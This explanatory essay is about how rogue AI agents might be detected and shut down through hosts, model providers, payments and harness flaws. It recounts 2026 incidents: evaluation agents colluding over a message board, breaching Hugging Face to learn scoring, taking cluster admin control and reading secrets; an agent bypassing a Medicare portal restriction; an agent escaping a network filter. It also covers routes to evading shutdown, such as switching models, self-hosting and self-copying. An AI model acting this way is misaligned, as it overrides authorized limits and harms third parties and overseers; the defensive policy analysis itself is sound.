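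The author expects such agents to run scams, send spam and use up computing power, and compares them to computer viruses. In a comment, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%.

Someone first has to notice the agent, which by default looks like any other web application that calls a language model. After that, the post describes these paths:

| Path | Who acts | When it works | What weakens it |
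|---|---|---|---|
| Close the server | The hosting company | The agent is on the open web with an ordinary host | The agent runs on a distributed network |
| Refuse the model calls | The model provider | Only a few models are good enough to run the agent | The agent can use another model |
| Cut off the money | Card companies, token issuers | The agent pays by card | Agents may issue new tokens faster than anyone can shut down old ones |
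| Exploit flaws in the harness | Whoever finds the flaws | Many agents run the same unpatched software | Developers fix the flaws |

According to the post, shutting down an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult. The hardest case is an agent that uses an open model on a network with no central gatekeeper. Exploiting flaws in the harness to stop rogue OpenClaw agents could also stop those of ordinary owners, who run the same software. The post doesn't mention this drawback.

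A reader objected that an agent able to switch between API providers or fall back on a local open model "cannot be shut down at the inference layer". The author replied that, as far as they knew, open models were still bad at long tasks, so the few companies with good enough models would have "a very powerful point of intervention". The author added that this would get much harder to use once there were many different kinds of agents.

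### Recognizing the agent's calls

If a victim or the owner reports the account behind an agent, the provider can block it in minutes.

If no one reports an agent, the provider has to search its traffic to find it. Another reader of the post estimated that model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day. The idle OpenClaw agent described earlier uses 732,000 tokens a day, or about one in every 14 million tokens at a company that processes 10 trillion. Its calls also look much like those of an agent whose owner is asleep, since both run on a timer with no human messages.

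Suppose a provider has a million accounts that run agents, and 100 of the agents are out of their owners' control. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 rogue agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be rogue. For half of them to be rogue, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate account in 11,000.

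The provider can still use a detector this inaccurate to choose accounts for human review, but automatically blocking every flagged account would cut off thousands of customers who did nothing wrong.

### Acting in time

Several incidents in 2026 show how long it can take a company to find out what its own agents have done.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

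From July 11 to 13, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

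The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity then declined. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, a separate alert led OpenAI to the evaluation, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents.

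Shutting everything down took even longer, because a company can only switch off the copies it knows about. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

#### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When the site denied it some information, the agent got around the restriction and opened public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*.

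OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays that the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, which staff checked once a day. They read it on September 11, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

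OpenAI could have stopped this agent at any time, but it didn't know there was a reason to. It later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia sooner. The delays left the Australian government unable to check its own systems, but they didn't affect OpenAI's ability to stop the agent.

#### Claude's evaluations and OpenAI's September pause

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes Anthropic's late July review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached real systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour but ran on 15 systems belonging to strangers. A provider would have needed to notice within minutes to prevent that.

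OpenAI moved faster in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and inference involving tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI was willing to stop work that had not itself caused a problem.

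| Incident | Agent acted | Company learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude evaluations | From April | Late July | About three months for the earliest run |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Network filter | September 20 | By September 25 | 5 days at most |

These cases probably overstate the usual delay, because incidents that a company stops at once rarely make the news. The agents were also in research settings, with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have. OpenAI says its production prompt and harness can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, and its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran the tests behind these claims itself, after it knew what to look for.

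Delay in stopping an agent matters more if the agent copies itself. If each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average and nobody takes any down, one agent becomes an average of about 1.6 after nine days and 15 after 54 days.

### Whether another model will do

The March post's argument for relying on API providers depended on open models being too weak for long tasks. The leading open models are no longer too weak for tasks that take a person several hours. One reader of the post predicted that open models would match the closed models of that time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, in six to nine months. GLM-5.2 matched them on CAISI's cyber tests after about four months.

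A substitute helps an agent only if the agent can reach it. An ordinary OpenClaw agent with one key and no fallback stops when its provider cuts it off, just as it does when its model is retired before it has switched to another. The owner can set up another model, but if the owner has forgotten the agent, there may be nobody to do so.

If an agent has accounts with several providers, all of them have to refuse it to stop it. If each provider independently had a 90% chance of recognizing and blocking the agent, the chance that all of them would do so is 59% with five providers and 35% with ten. Those chances would improve if the first provider to identify the agent warned the rest. Even then, an agent that could run open weights on its own server wouldn't need any of them.

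Losing the best model can still limit the harm an agent does. An unreleased, internal OpenAI research model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An outside agent cut off from a model like that would have to continue with a weaker one and might fail at the same attack.

### What a block costs other customers

Blocking one account affects one customer, so a provider that has correctly identified the agent has little reason to hesitate. The potential harm from blocking rises quickly when the provider isn't sure it has identified the agent.

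If the detector in the earlier example flagged 10,000 legitimate accounts, and each ran a busy agent on Fable 5.2 at $3,940 a month, blocking them all would cost the provider about $39 million a month in sales. Some of those customers might not come back. The provider would probably accept these losses to prevent an imminent disaster, but not to stop a few spam campaigns.

Anthropic's April rule against using subscriptions through OpenClaw and its suspension of Fable 5 show that a provider can cut off large groups of users. They are weaker evidence that a provider would cut off that many users to stop a handful of agents.

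A reader of the post warned that partial measures could make things worse, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the toughest bacteria alive. If a block removes the agents that are easiest to recognize, the survivors have less competition and may spread. The author agreed that this could happen once agents were copying themselves and changing, and also gave the example of Emotet, a malicious program that was spreading again within a year after police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021.

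### The same test for a self-hosted agent

No model provider can refuse service to an agent that runs its own copy of the weights, but the other parties listed earlier, such as a rental company or an internet supplier, still can. The police can also seize a server that the owner bought, but they first have to find the building it is in.

The server probably won't run for years without repair. At the rate of breakdowns assumed earlier, a single server would have a 14% chance of failing by itself within nine days and a 59% chance within 54 days, the time OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach.

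But people can't decide when the server will fail for lack of upkeep, so waiting for that is a poor way to stop an agent that is doing harm now. An agent that can repair its server, or has a second one, may also keep running far longer.

Someone also has to pay for the hardware. Four B200s cost about $11,520 a month at the rates assumed earlier, and an agent is unlikely to earn that much itself. If an agent pays by card, the card company has a way to stop it. Most self-hosted agents have an owner whose card pays for the server. The owner can stop the agent, and a court can order the owner to do so. Money is least useful as a control when a wealthy owner wants the agent to keep running.

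### When a provider's own agents misbehave

An agent is rogue if no human has authorized what it is doing. It is also sovereign if it pays for its own computing and its weights aren't stored in any one place where a person could shut it down. An agent that rented its own servers and did honest freelance work could be sovereign without being rogue.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign. They did not copy their weights or try to buy computing power elsewhere, so as a last resort somebody could have cut the power to OpenAI's machines. An agent that runs on a closed API can't be fully sovereign either, because another company holds the weights.

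OpenAI owned the agents, supplied their model and ran their servers, so no outside provider could cancel a key and no rental company could close an account. Apart from OpenAI, only the companies whose services the agents were using could refuse them. One of those companies, Hugging Face, detected the attack.

In some ways, this should have been the easiest case for shutting agents off. OpenAI had complete logs and could read the agents' reasoning. It had no paying customers to inconvenience, and the agents had no other model to turn to, so the premises about cost and substitutes nearly held. The attack still ran to completion because OpenAI hadn't recognized what was happening.

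OpenAI was also the only party that could decide to stop the evaluation. When its staff let the run continue on June 27, nobody outside the company knew enough to object. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the public account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

Agents that run on a company's own machines may also reach the systems that control them. On July 19, the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders still stopped the runs that evening. An agent that calls another company's API would normally find it harder to reach the provider's controls.

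### Proposals for detection and response

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that each group able to stop an agent plan how it would do so. Hosting companies would look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers and monitor them for dangerous behavior. Model providers would work out how to recognize and block such calls, and financial companies would decide when an agent's account needs stricter identity checks. It also recommends testing whether agents can set themselves up on a new host, keep running for a week and make more copies.

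Frequent model calls are a weak sign of trouble because legitimate OpenClaw agents on rented servers make them too. An agent that runs on a self-hosted model doesn't call an outside provider, so its server host would have to look for other signs.

Identity checks on cloud customers would help investigators find the person behind an account, but they might not keep a capable agent out. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a scenario that branches off from the AI Futures Project's separate forecast *AI 2027*, describes a fictional future in which 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, after the release of a capable open model. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centers, so they require strict identity checks from cloud companies. Many of the AIs get past the checks by hacking or recruiting human helpers. In one episode, a cloud provider notices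 that a powerful AI has rented its machines, and someone there sells the weights instead of reporting it. The numbers are forecasts for a story, but the incentive not to report is realistic, since a host that reports an AI customer loses that customer's payments.

#### Identifiers for agents

Another proposal is to give every agent a persistent identifier. Services could use it to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person, and agents with no responsible person would have their own identifiers. An agent that committed crimes would be blacklisted and lose access to accounts and money. Supporters prefer this to banning sovereign agents, because a ban would leave law-abiding ones with no legal way to earn money.

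The March post sketched a way to do this for defensive agents, which security organizations might run against rogue ones. A recognized organization would use a secret key to sign a record containing the agent's identifier and the time. A model provider could check the signature and accept the agent until the record expired, when the agent would ideally shut itself down.

Identifiers would make detection more accurate. If 95% of the legitimate agents in the earlier example carried a valid identifier and none of the rogue ones did, the provider would only have to screen the rest. The detector would then wrongly flag about 500 accounts instead of 10,000, and about 15% of flagged accounts would belong to rogue agents. This would not work if rogue agents could steal valid identifiers.

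If a blacklist covered every agent that used the same model as the offender, developers would have a strong reason to make their models behave, but innocent owners would lose their agents, as Fable 5's users did. Blacklisting individual agents would spare those owners, but an agent that can copy itself might return under a new identifier. A blacklist would also reduce privacy for people who want to speak anonymously through an agent.

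#### Faster decisions

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds concerning activity in a model's reasoning or actions. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations when nobody responds. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

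This rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff saw suspicious activity and let it continue, by treating doubt as a reason to stop. An hour would still have been too slow to prevent much of the damage from the package that Claude Mythos 5 published, so the fastest cases need software that can stop an agent without waiting for a person.

IST found that a lack of real-time monitoring was common to the summer's incidents. In 2025 it had also run exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI company, which showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The Medicare case suggests that companies and governments should also agree in advance whom to call, because emailing a public inbox is a slow way to report a break-in.

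### Whether more open weights would help defenders

A provider's power to refuse customers can also hinder people trying to stop an agent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis. This is a good argument for open weights, because a defender with a copy can analyze malicious code without a provider's permission, and nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency.

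*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post from early 2025, argues that most safety research assumes that whoever runs a model wants to control it. But people who download open weights may remove the safeguards or deliberately tell an agent to cause harm.

Researchers the author spoke to in 2024 were less worried. They expected dangerous behavior to appear first in closed models, which were ahead, leaving time to stop the release of open ones. The author gives four reasons to doubt this. Companies might not report what they find, and nobody has agreed on what would count as a serious warning. Other developers might keep releasing their models anyway, and governments haven't committed to stopping them.

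The author also doubts that governments could enforce a ban quickly enough. A ban would have to be worldwide, and it would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Effective enforcement might also require surveillance that few people would accept. The author does not support such a ban. At the time, the author cited an estimate that open models were about a year behind closed ones. Most of the leading open models that Raschka listed in December 2026 were two to six months behind at launch, which leaves governments less time to act.

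Tests at release can't show that an open model will stay safe, because people may later learn to do more with its weights. A reader of that post pointed out that a method published in February 2025 could cheaply turn Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, into a reasoning model with about 1,000 training examples.

Another reader, who researches AI control, thought the world would still be better off if the more powerful developers kept their models under control, because those models could defend against the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. This depends on the best models staying ahead and on defenders being allowed to use them. A third reader noted that open weights don't give a small group the computing power to run many copies, so well-funded defenders could have an advantage even if everyone had the same model.

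These arguments are reasons to give defenders better access to strong models, but they don't show whether that requires open weights. A provider can approve security teams for less restricted models, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak program, and can still refuse everyone else. Approval helps only if the team already has it when an attack begins. A team with open weights doesn't need approval, but it needs enough GPUs to run the model.
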